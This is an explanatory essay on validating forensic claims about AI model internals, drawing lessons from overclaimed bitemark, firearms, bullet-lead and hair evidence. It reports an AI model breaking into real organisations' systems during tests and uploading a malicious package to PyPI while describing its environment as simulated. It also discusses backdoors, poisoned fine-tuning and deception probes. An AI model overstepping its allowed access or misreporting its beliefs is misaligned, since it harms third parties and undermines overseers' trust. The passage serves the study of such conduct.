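# Validation standards for forensic claims about AI model internals

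## What a forensic claim about a model's internals is

A forensic claim is a claim about a particular past event or object that someone makes to settle a dispute or justify a decision, and that an opponent may contest. Familiar examples from criminal trials are that a particular gun fired a bullet or that a particular man's teeth left a mark. Companies, courts and regulators now make similar claims about the internals of AI models. Their evidence is often an internal signature, which is a pattern in the numbers that make up a model, or that it computes as it runs, that someone takes as a sign of the model's origin, contents or state.

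AI forensics is the study of AI systems as objects of investigation, though the phrase often means using AI to help with ordinary investigations. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They wanted it to meet the guidelines that US courts apply to expert evidence, which cover whether a procedure is testable, has a known error rate, has gone through peer review and is accepted by the relevant scientists. One of their subfields was "model ballistics", which means working out a suspicious model's type and creators, by analogy with a weapon used in a shooting. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses the term for tracing where a model came from. The term is a slightly unlucky choice, because practitioners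 of some older matching disciplines, including bitemark comparison, claimed far more than their evidence supported.

### Weights, activations, probes and features

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed while it runs. For example, a toy spam filter might count how often the word "free" occurs in an email and multiply the count by 1.7. The 1.7 is a weight, because the filter learned it in training and applies it to every email. If "free" occurs three times, the filter computes 5.1 and passes it to its next step. The 5.1 is an activation, a number the model computes internally while processing a particular input, and the next email will probably produce a different one. A large language model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every fragment of text. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and compare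 it with another, but activations are normally discarded once the model has used them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as lying, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might run a few hundred true and a few hundred false statements through the model, record the activations for each, and fit a boundary between the two sets. The probe then scores new activations by which side of the boundary they fall on. In a 2024 post on catching "sleeper agents" (models that behave well until a hidden trigger changes their behavior), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggested that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. If so, a probe could detect deception that the model's output doesn't reveal.

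A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers have labeled. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. Suppose one entry is strong on texts about malware that hides itself and weak on nearly everything else. A researcher looks at the examples and labels the entry "rootkit/backdoor". *White-Box Interpretability* lists this label from Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, along with "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers choose the property before they look for it with a probe, but they name a feature only after finding its direction. The label is therefore an interpretation, although the feature's strength is a measurement.

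### Origin, content and state

An origin claim is about a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models from whose weights it was trained. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped the company Naver Cloud from a state programme to develop national AI models. The Asia Business Daily reported that this was because Naver took a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, and its weights from a Chinese model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports the vice-minister's explanation that a team starting from an open model must reset the weights completely and rebuild them with its own data. Naver's reply that it could replace the encoder did not deny that it had used the Chinese one.

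Another Korean company, Upstage, flatly denied a similar accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs Sionic AI, compared Upstage's Solar Open 100B with GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their LayerNorm parameters, KoreaTechDesk reported. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and LayerNorm parameters are a small group of weights that help keep a network's values in a steady range. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that these parameters are about 0.0004% of the model and called the resemblance a "statistical illusion", according to Digital Today. Both figures can be correct, and the dispute is over what can be concluded from them, as it was in 2025 when critics alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen.

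A content claim is a claim that a model stores something, such as a protected text or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. In November 2025 a Munich court upheld most of a claim by GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI, finding that song lyrics were physically fixed in the company's models. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the court needed little more than a comparison between the original lyrics and the output from a simple request for the chorus of a named song. The court therefore based a finding about the models' weights on their outputs. The judges held that it "can remain open how memorization works in detail", in the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (*Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

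Also in 2025, the High Court in England reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, in Getty Images' case against its developer, Stability AI. The judge found that the model's weights do not store the copyright works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which quotes the ruling. Getty has appealed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The two rulings concern different models and different statutes, so both could be right, but "stores" does not yet have one technical meaning that an expert could testify to.

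A state claim is about what was going on in a model at a given moment, such as that it was lying or that it knew someone was testing it. Anthropic made one in July 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests and said they had done so because they falsely believed that everything they could reach was simulated. In September the company withdrew that explanation. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", Anthropic wrote, since the claims rested only on what Claude had said it believed.

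For the revised account, the company still relied mainly on the models' actions and written reasoning, but it added experiments that could test that reasoning. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of actions. The company then examined the model's activations with two tools. The first translates activations into paragraphs of English, and for 44 of the 234 actions that explicitly described the environment as simulated (19%), the translation contained a signal that it was real.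 The second found traces of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic regards this as inconclusive on its own and only "weakly" suggestive of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, and warns that the first tool can confabulate.

That wording is careful, but the same model's system card, Anthropic's published description of its properties and risks, is much less guarded. It states that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The passages concern different episodes and may both be right, but readers have no scale for comparing "indicate" with "weakly suggest". In the Korean disputes, somebody at Upstage knows how Solar Open began. State claims are harder to settle because nobody has that sort of knowledge about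 what Mythos 5 believed.

### How a forensic claim differs from a research finding

Suppose a researcher reports that a probe separates true statements from false ones across a thousand examples. This result describes an average, so it can hold despite some exceptions. If an auditor then uses the same probe to claim that a model lied in a particular conversation, the exceptions matter much more, because that conversation may be one of them. The opposing party has a reason to argue that it is, and may have the money to hire an expert. The claim may also lead to a sanction or a judgment.

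Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "evidentiary" to mean that a finding must hold up when an outsider challenges it, whether the audience is a judge, a regulator or the other party to a contract. This requires intact evidence, reproducible results and a record of who handled the evidence, none of which ordinary debugging demands. They point out that interpretability techniques mostly explain how a model behaves in general, rather than reconstruct one past incident from evidence under custody.

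They also confine forensics to what happens after an incident and leave out audits, which they treat as checks before deployment. The line seems too tight. Naver lost its place in the Korean programme without any incident, and an auditor's finding that a model knew it was being tested is as open to challenge as anything said in court. Forensic claims turn up in three settings:

- Audits decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to keep in use.
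- Disputes decide whether one party has wronged another and what it owes.
- Regulation decides whether a company has met a public duty, and what happens if it has not.

All of them involve an examiner, the person, team or AI system that applies the method and states the finding. AI systems are included because they already do some of this work. In its September assessment, Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the outputs, and it acknowledges that its staff could not check all the grades by hand. By then the company had also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the same incidents.

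### What an examiner can see

The claims an examiner can make depend first on what the examiner can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical incident. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which has access to a document store, customer histories and a tool for executing transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned examples in its fine-tuning (later, narrower training), a corrupted document in the store, instructions an attacker planted in text the assistant read, a model update, or a weak check on the transaction tool.

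Three parties investigate. The model's provider has white-box access, which in this scheme covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced them. The advisory firm has grey-box access, which covers everything around the model, such as logs and prompts, but nothing inside it. An outside regulator has black-box access, which covers inputs, outputs and anything else the other two agree to share.

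| | Provider (white-box) | Advisory firm (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can collect | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Logs, prompts, customer history, document store, records of tool use | Reported outputs and what the firm supplies |
| Can do | Trace behaviour to training examples, compare weights with a clean version, probe activations | Match up the records, replay inputs through the parts it controls | Question the model, or study an imitation of it |
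| Finds | A link from the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the policy checks ran as configured | The harm is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

By the time the regulator arrives, the provider has also updated the model, and nothing ties the harmful answers to a particular version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of which model, configuration and documents produced a given behaviour, but no such mechanism is standard yet.

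Activations are the most perishable evidence. The same paper ranks nine layers of an AI system by how fast they decay, and puts the contents of the processor's memory, which include activations, first because the next request may overwrite them. Weights come eighth and training data ninth. Both are durable, but the people harmed usually can't get access to them. An examiner who has the exact weights and the full text of the incident can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. A state claim will therefore usually rest on a reconstruction, and is only as reliable as the match between the saved model and text and those in the incident.

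The terms for levels of access are not settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for partial access to internals, including activations. An examiner with that access can run a probe, which is not possible with grey-box access as Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, source code, logs and documentation. Under that scheme, the provider's decisive finding in the invented case needed more than white-box access, because it depended on the fine-tuning data. A report that gives only a label such as "grey-box" leaves out exactly what the examiner had access to, which is what a challenger most needs to know.

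Most outsiders have very little access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators are often restricted to black-box access and get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

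### Whether the model itself is good evidence

In the invented case, confidence rises with access, so the party that can open the model reaches the firmest conclusion. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, give nearly the opposite advice. They listed the traces that an AI system leaves over its life, from policy documents to usage logs, and paired each with the questions it might help an investigator answer. For each pair, they judged whether investigators can obtain the trace, and whether analysing it requires established techniques, adapted ones, or ones that do not exist yet.

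Established techniques can answer questions about a model's surroundings, such as whether someone swapped the model during deployment and what actions an AI system took. Looking for tampering in training data mostly requires adapted techniques because of the volume of data. Questions that need new techniques include whether a model is the product of theft (origin), whether it memorised particular content (content), and what its intended purpose and capabilities are. The questions listed do not include whether a model was lying. The closest is probably what caused the system to take a particular action, which also needs new techniques.

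Staeves and colleagues conclude that, for now, investigators should often treat the model itself as a last resort, because methods for explaining how a model reached an output "have not yet been evaluated for their forensic value". Most of these methods require valid input data, which an investigation may not have, and their results have unquantified uncertainty, which makes them hard to defend in court.

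The two frameworks conflict less than they seem to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade what an examiner has access to, and they also caution that white-box techniques yield indicators, not automatic proof, and are often approximate and difficult to reproduce independently. "High confidence" in their table describes that access and comes with no error rate. Staeves and colleagues ask whether an existing method gives a valid result, so a working tool for comparing two models' weights does not by itself move the theft question out of the "new techniques" group.

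Neither scheme has been tested much. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call theirs a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations. Staeves and colleagues applied theirs to one investigation, the US inquiry into a 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, where most of the relevant traces were policies and other documents. Their advice to start with such documents is sound for origin claims, since training logs, version histories and bills for rented hardware can show who trained which model. It helps much less with state claims, because no company document records what a model believed.

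## How bitemark, toolmark and bullet-lead evidence was overclaimed and reformed

Courts have often relied on examiners who compare patterns when no document or witness can show where a mark came from. American prosecutors used such examiners for most of the twentieth century, but scientific bodies did not scrutinise their methods closely until the 2000s. They found different faults in different methods, so a reform that fixes one fault can leave the others in place. Bitemark analysis rested on premises that nobody had established. Firearms examiners had a plausible method but no rule for when to declare a match. Bullet-lead analysts measured accurately but drew conclusions that their measurements couldn't support. Hair examiners often told juries more than they had put in writing.

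### Bitemarks

Steven Mark Chaney served 28 years in Texas on a wrongful murder conviction that relied on the testimony of two forensic dentists, according to the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people (The Texas Tribune, 2016). In the dentists' method, an examiner photographs an injury that looks like a bite, makes a cast of the suspect's teeth, traces or scans the biting edges, and lays the result over the photograph to see whether the two correspond.

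A match between a bitemark and a suspect's teeth is informative only if people's front teeth differ, skin records the differences accurately, and examiners can read the record. In *Bitemark Analysis*, Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) reviewed about 400 sources for NIST, the US standards institute, and concluded that the data support none of these premises. NIST finalised the review in March 2023 with only minor updates.

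In 1984, Rawson and colleagues X-rayed 397 wax bites and estimated that the lower teeth alone could take up about six trillion combinations of positions. They inferred that a match on five teeth would identify one person. Such a large number is easy to reach by multiplying, since six teeth with 100 possible positions each give a trillion combinations. But the result describes real mouths only if all positions are equally common and each tooth moves independently of its neighbours, which is unlikely in a crowded jaw. Rawson's team did not examine whether tooth positions were correlated or compare the 397 bites with one another to look for duplicates. Bush and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2011 on 3D scans of 344 dental casts. They found that some tooth positions are much more common than others, and that similar sets of teeth turn up more often than Rawson's paper had suggested.

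Ron Fearnhead, of the London Hospital Medical College, reported in 1960 that he had correctly matched models of teeth to bites in cheese, apples and chocolate, but had then found an unrelated model that fitted the marks "just as perfectly". He concluded that courts should never admit an identification based on tooth marks bruised into flesh.

Skin records bitemarks less accurately than cheese does. Lewis and Marroquin (2015) pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions. Tooth widths in the marks were off by as much as 53.8%, and the width of the whole arch by as much as 41.9%. The distortion was uneven, so an examiner can't correct for it by enlarging or shrinking the photograph. When Bush and colleagues repeatedly bit cadavers with a single set of teeth, no two marks looked the same. In another cadaver study, Miller and colleagues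 could not exclude up to 16% of the decoy sets of teeth. Dead skin doesn't swell, bruise or heal, so real cases are probably harder.

Examiners also disagree about what they are looking at. Freeman and Pretty (2015) showed 39 analysts photographs from 100 cases and asked whether the picture was good enough to judge, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether it showed distinct arches and tooth marks. Agreement across the three questions reached 90% in only 8 cases. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, but when analysts disagree about whether an injury is a bite, some of them must be wrong. Reesu and Brown (2016) found that British odontologists (forensic dentists) sometimes changed their own judgments when they re-examined the same marks eight weeks later.

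Three American odontologists' organisations replied jointly in 2023 in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They accept many of the review's details but object to the breadth of its conclusions. They point out that the known misidentifications date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the profession has since stopped attributing bitemarks to individuals. Its 2018 guidelines allow an examiner only three findings about a set of teeth: excluded, not excluded, or inconclusive. The organisations also complain that the review ignored useful intermediate questions, such as whether firmer parts of the body hold a usable mark, or whether distortion can ever make a child's bite look like an adult's. They suspect that the studies of disagreement between examiners measured poor training as much as the method.

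Their best argument is that teeth don't have to be unique to help identify people, since height and eye colour aren't unique and both help. That is fair, but the weight of a shared trait depends on how common it is, and the organisations concede that the field still needs better figures for that. Using bitemarks only to exclude suspects doesn't solve the problem either, because an examiner still has to know how much a bitemark can differ from the teeth that made it. If it can differ by 40 or 50%, the examiner may exclude the real biter and fail to exclude an innocent person. Sauerwein and colleagues accordingly found no support for exclusions.

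The organisations struggle to do the missing research because ethics boards are reluctant to approve experiments that injure people, and without such experiments there are few bites whose maker is known for certain. AI examiners will have less of an excuse, because researchers who want known examples of a backdoor can train models to contain one.

### Toolmarks

When a gun fires, its firing pin marks the cartridge case and its spiral-grooved barrel marks the bullet. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023), which summarises a review of more than a century of US case law, describes how examiners compare these toolmarks.

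Firearms examiners begin with "class characteristics", such as the calibre and the number and direction of the grooves, which many guns share. A clear difference in these rules a gun out. If the class characteristics agree, the examiner fires test rounds from the suspect gun and compares them with the crime-scene evidence under a comparison microscope, looking for "individual characteristics", fine marks left by random imperfections in the metal. The examiner then reports an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result.

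Most American examiners follow the rules of their professional body, the Association of Firearm and Toolmark Examiners. These permit an identification when two marks are in "sufficient agreement", which means that the chance of another tool having made the mark is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility". Critics reasonably call this circular, because the examiner needs sufficient agreement to declare a match, but judges whether the agreement is sufficient by whether he or she is convinced that the marks match.

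The obvious repair would be a numerical threshold for how many marks must agree. If an examiner finds 12 fine lines that agree between two cartridge cases, this is strong evidence if different guns agree on 12 lines once in ten million comparisons, but weak if they do so once in fifty. Choosing a threshold therefore requires knowing how often different guns agree by chance and how much the marks from a single gun vary from shot to shot. The field developed from practitioners' experience rather than such data. In a 2005 federal case, for example, the examiner had no database to consult and admitted relying mainly on subjective judgement. One examiner might in good faith require 8 matching lines and another 20, and the rules would provide no basis for saying either was wrong.

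Counting is also difficult because the examiner must first decide which marks are individual to one gun. Guns made in succession with the same worn tool can share fine marks, which examiners call subclass characteristics. If the examiner mistakes these for random imperfections, the agreement looks like much stronger evidence than it is.

Even so, firearms examiners may get the answer right. People recognise faces without being able to state a threshold, and researchers can measure their accuracy by testing them on cases with known answers. But for most of the method's history, courts accepted it without such measurements. In 1923 an Illinois court called an officer's claim to have identified the exact gun "preposterous", but by the 1970s and 1980s judges were routinely admitting firearms testimony.

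### Bullet lead

From the 1960s, law enforcement agencies could use chemical analysis when they had a bullet but no gun, or a fragment too mangled to show toolmarks. An FBI examiner took three samples from each crime-scene fragment and each of the suspect's bullets, and measured seven elements in the lead: arsenic, antimony, tin, copper, bismuth, silver and cadmium. If two bullets were indistinguishable on all seven, the examiner would testify that they probably came from the same "source".

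The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), a study requested by the FBI, found that the instruments were the best available for the job and the choice of elements was sensible, but the committee was less satisfied with the statistics. The FBI's written protocol used a procedure called chaining. The examiner calculates a range for each element in each bullet, two standard deviations (a measure of scatter) either side of the average, and then compares the bullets in sequence to build groups. Suppose three bullets have antimony ranges of 0.685–0.715%, 0.705–0.735% and 0.725–0.755%. The first overlaps the second and the second overlaps the third, so chaining can put all three in one group even though the first and third don't overlap.

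By then, FBI staff appeared to have replaced chaining with an unwritten rule of comparing bullets one to one. The FBI claimed this gave a false match only once in 2,500 comparisons. The committee recommended better statistical tests, which could have repaired this part of the method.

They could not have repaired the inference to a source. American manufacturers make bullets mainly from recycled car batteries. A smelter melts and refines the lead. The bullet maker then extrudes it into wire, cuts the wire into slugs, presses the slugs into bullets and stores them in bins. Many makers add scrap lead to the melt at irregular intervals, and the bins can mix bullets from different melts. The FBI's own research had found up to 14 distinct compositions in a single box of ammunition.

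The committee found that a volume of lead with uniform composition could yield anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small .22 bullets, out of 9 billion bullets produced each year. That is enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of 50, so thousands of unconnected people might own matching bullets, even though two bullets from the same box might differ. Different volumes of lead can also have the same composition by coincidence, and nobody knew how often this happened.

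The figure of 1 in 2,500 describes how often two bullets of different composition would pass as the same, but a jury needs to know how many other people could have had a matching bullet. A match would mean more in an isolated small town than in a large city, but the committee couldn't work out how much more because data on where ammunition is sold either did not exist or were trade secrets. The committee would let an examiner testify that a match makes it more likely that two bullets came from the same volume of lead. It ruled out any mention of boxes of ammunition and any estimate of the probability that the bullet came from the defendant.

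The similarity score in the Korean dispute over Solar Open has the same weakness. We can conclude little about lineage from it until someone shows how often unrelated models score as high.

When the report was released, the FBI defended the method by citing about 50 publications. It also suspended the tests and spent 15 months adopting the report's recommendations and revalidating its protocol. In September 2005, it permanently ended bullet-lead analysis. The FBI said that it still supported the underlying science, but that the examinations were expensive and neither scientists nor manufacturers could say definitively what an association between bullets meant, a question the improved protocol had not answered.

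*FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* (Sniffen, 2005) reported that the FBI was notifying about 300 law enforcement agencies that had received positive matches, so they could take whatever action they thought appropriate. The FBI did not admit that any particular result was wrong. Two years later, journalists raised concerns that the message had been unclear and had not reached the right people, and the FBI (2007) announced another round of outreach and case reviews.

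### Hair testimony

Hair examiners use a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect on more than 20 characteristics. At best, this can show that the suspect might be the source. In 2015 the FBI published the first results of a review of what its examiners had told juries. It conducted the review with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers.

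NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that the government had identified nearly 3,000 cases from before 2000 and reviewed about 500 of them. In 268 of the reviewed cases, an examiner's trial testimony helped incriminate the defendant, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed. A 2018 update put the error rate at 93% of 484 cases.

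Newspapers and commentators often took the 96% to mean that the FBI had matched the wrong hairs almost every time. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, explain why it doesn't. The reviewers counted statements that exceeded the limits of the science, and an examiner can overstate a match that happens to be correct. A rate of 96% for erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of false matches from zero to 100%. The reviewers sorted the overstatements into three types:

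- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from the defendant.
- The examiner offered a probability that had no basis in data.
- The examiner cited long experience, such as the number of hairs examined, as a sign of accuracy.

Erroneous statements were 86% more common in FBI testimony than in the FBI's written reports. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is pressure to convict. Part of the gap might also come from people speaking more loosely under questioning, but the jury still heard those statements.

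Cole and colleagues also looked at the hair evidence in 125 convictions that ended in exoneration. State and local examiners, many of them trained by the FBI, had testified erroneously in only 39% of their cases, though this may be an underestimate because complete transcripts were missing for 70% of the cases. Still, in many of the wrongful convictions the examiner said nothing the FBI would have classed as an error, typically testifying that the hairs were "similar" or "consistent with" a common source. In 1985 a jury convicted Steven Avery, who was later exonerated, even though the examiner had conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that a common source was merely "not impossible".

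This sample of wrongful convictions shows that cautious wording is a weak safeguard when the method itself discriminates poorly, but because it includes no other cases, it can't show how often such wording misleads juries. AI auditors should be wary of relying on phrases like "consistent with deception," which are easy to write.

### What the reforms changed

The National Academies' 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, made the validity of forensic methods a public issue. Until the 1990s, defendants who challenged firearms evidence had mostly attacked the expert's qualifications. The report found that firearms examiners had no precisely defined process and could not specify how many points of similarity justified a given level of confidence. It also found no accepted statistics on how often particular hair characteristics occur and no uniform standard for a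 hair match, as NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* recounts. The report called for studies of whether forensic methods were valid and for an independent federal institute to oversee the field, but Congress never created the institute.

PCAST, the US President's council of science advisers, went further in 2016 by applying an explicit test of foundational validity, which requires evidence from suitable studies that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate to a known degree. Bitemark analysis was "far from meeting" this standard. Firearms comparison also fell short, because PCAST found only one appropriately designed study of it. Defence lawyers now had a benchmark to cite, and challenges to firearms evidence surged, though most failed. The Justice Department immediately announced that it would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit.

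NIST conducts its foundation reviews in response to the 2009 report's call for studies, and Congress began funding them in 2018. NIST examines the published evidence for a method without waiting for the question to come up in court. *Scientific Foundation Reviews* lists five subjects: digital evidence, DNA mixtures, bitemarks, firearms and footwear impressions. In September 2023 it still listed the firearms review as future work. NIST is not a regulator, so laboratories and courts are free to ignore its findings.

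Texas came closest to acting on the bitemark evidence. In February 2016 its Forensic Science Commission recommended that courts stop admitting bitemark comparisons until researchers had established, among other things, criteria for telling human bites from other injuries, and had shown that examiners could apply them reliably. The 2009 report had found no scientific basis for identifying a biter to the exclusion of everyone else, but the Innocence Project's *In a Landmark Decision, Texas Forensic Science Commission Issues Moratorium* points out that the report had not said courts should reject the evidence.

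The commission also ordered a review of past cases, and the odontologists' board offered the help of its nine certified members in Texas. Fifty-six years after Fearnhead's experiment, the board said that research was slow but under way (Texas Forensic Science Commission minutes, 2016). But the commission could not impose a ban, as Fox News' *Texas 1st state to recommend court ban on bite mark evidence* noted, and the state's rules of evidence still allowed forensic dentists to testify.

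The United Kingdom chose to regulate forensic science. England and Wales have had a Forensic Science Regulator since 2007, but the post had no legal powers until the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. The regulator now issues a binding code of practice, in force since October 2023, and can investigate providers and order them to stop work that puts the course of justice at risk. Neither NIST nor the Texas commission can order a provider to stop work. Courts still decide admissibility, and a judge may consider a breach of the code, but a breach does not automatically exclude the evidence.

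### What accreditation certifies

Regulators and laboratories rely on accreditation, in which an outside body checks a laboratory against a published standard. Assessors look at whether the laboratory has written procedures, competent staff and calibrated equipment, and whether it follows those procedures. They also expect it to have validated its methods, but they review the laboratory's own evidence and don't run the large studies that would show how often a method gives the wrong answer. Accreditation helps prevent sloppy work. The bullet-lead committee found much to improve in the FBI Laboratory's quality assurance, including its testing of examiners and an analytical protocol that lacked some details of the procedure, but even with all of those improvements, jurors would not have known how many people owned matching bullets.

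In an even clearer example, the odontologists' response cites their certifying board's accreditation as a sign of progress. The accreditation was renewed for 2023–2028 after what the response calls a demanding process, and NIST finalised its bitemark review in 2023. The accreditation and the review don't conflict, because the accreditors assessed how the board certifies dentists, while NIST assessed whether a bitemark contains the information the dentists look for. An accredited AI auditor could likewise follow every step of a procedure built on a probe that doesn't work.

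Accreditation can also miss the methods that most need attention. In Texas, bitemark comparison was not an accredited discipline. The San Antonio Current reported after the 2016 recommendation that laboratories had a duty to report negligence to the commission but did not think the duty covered bitemark work.

### Where reform stalled

Bullet-lead analysis is the only method here that its main user, the FBI, abandoned altogether. The FBI ran the tests, so it could make that decision alone. Many laboratories perform firearms comparison, which is central to far more prosecutions. US courts mostly still admitted it in 2023, though a growing number restricted what examiners could say. The FBI has stopped making the kinds of statement it condemned in its hair review, and since 2000 it has routinely used DNA testing on hair alongside microscopic comparison. In 2015 some jurisdictions still used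 microscopic comparison where they considered DNA testing too slow or too expensive.

The search for past errors has gone worst. Over 25 years, the FBI had trained several hundred state and local hair examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language, so their cases needed checking too. In 2013 the main accreditor of American crime laboratories encouraged its members to review their old hair testimony but did not require it, according to NIJ, the Justice Department's research agency. The FBI also urged the states to carry out reviews. Cole and colleagues found no more than 17 states that had begun one, and none had published results by December 2023.

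## Does the method measure what it claims to measure?

American courts admitted hair, bitemark and firearms comparison for decades before anyone properly measured how often examiners got the right answer. In its 2016 report, PCAST argued that this measurement has to come first. It distinguished whether a method can work at all from whether it worked in the case before the court.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

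For foundational validity, PCAST requires researchers to measure a method's repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy as probabilities. Repeatability is the probability that an examiner who analyses the same samples twice gets the same result, and reproducibility is the probability that different examiners do. Accuracy covers the probability of a right answer both when two samples share a source and when they don't. The method needn't be perfect, but these probabilities must be high enough for the intended use.

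Validity as applied concerns the particular case. Examiners must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, must have used it reliably in this case, and must let others inspect the procedures, results and notes. The samples in the foundational studies must also resemble the evidence in the case. Suppose researchers have shown that a probe picks out false answers to short factual questions. An auditor who runs it on a ten-hour programming session may follow every instruction and still have no valid result, because nobody has tested the probe on anything like that session.

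A plausible method may still not measure what it claims to measure. DNA analysis rests on excellent science, and people hailed it as infallible when it reached American courts in the late 1980s. But the laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding whether two patterns matched, or for working out how often patterns would match by chance. After a New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989, scientists developed those procedures, and analysis of DNA from a single person became the "gold standard" of forensic science.

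Peer review and wide use don't establish validity either. PCAST points out that pseudosciences also have journals, professional societies and certificates. Examiners learn little about their accuracy from long experience because they rarely find out the right answer in real cases. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, on the grounds that the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. This assumes that every mistake was discovered. Researchers who have labelled features for years are in much the same position, since nobody tells them which labels were wrong.

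PCAST also separates objective methods from subjective ones. The steps of an objective method are specified so precisely that a machine could carry them out, and researchers can validate each step individually. In a subjective method, someone has to judge which features to select or how much similarity is enough, so researchers must test the whole procedure by giving many examiners many problems with known answers. Computers do much of the work in studying model internals, and computing an activation is objective. But a person or a language model then chooses a feature, names it and decides which activity to report. Those steps involve the kind of judgement that makes a method subjective by PCAST's definition.

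### The bitemark premises, restated for models

A claim based on an internal signature depends on counterparts to the three premises that NIST's reviewers found unsupported for bitemarks:

- The signature is distinctive, meaning that it appears in models with the property and seldom in others.
- The signature survives training and deployment, so that it still means what it meant when researchers studied it.
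- The tool reads the signature correctly.

Outsiders can rarely judge how distinctive a finding is. PCAST imagines an expert telling jurors that, in two DNA samples, part of a certain gene is precisely 174 nucleotides long. This match is unimpressive because more than 99.9% of people have a fragment of that length, but most jurors couldn't know that. Similarly, a "concealment" feature that was active when a model deleted a file sounds damning, but it may be active whenever the model deletes a file.

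Further training can distort a signature, much as swelling and healing distort a bite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known quirk to test detection methods. It found that what interpretability methods reveal depends strongly on how the quirk was trained in. For sparse autoencoders, the main measure was how many of the 150 features most active while the model answered unrelated prompts had anything to do with the quirk.

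Validation findings are harder to generalize for AI models than for bitemarks. Human jaws grow in broadly the same way, so researchers can learn something about everyone's teeth from a few hundred dental casts. They may learn little from one model's features about another model, or even about next month's version of the same one. Developers release new versions so often that a validation study may be out of date before anyone relies on it.

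### Explanations for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted what was in the photographs. It tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

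*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates a similar problem in language models. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they reduced these averages to principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and checked whether each component correlated with the reviewer's opinion of the film. Some components passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance.

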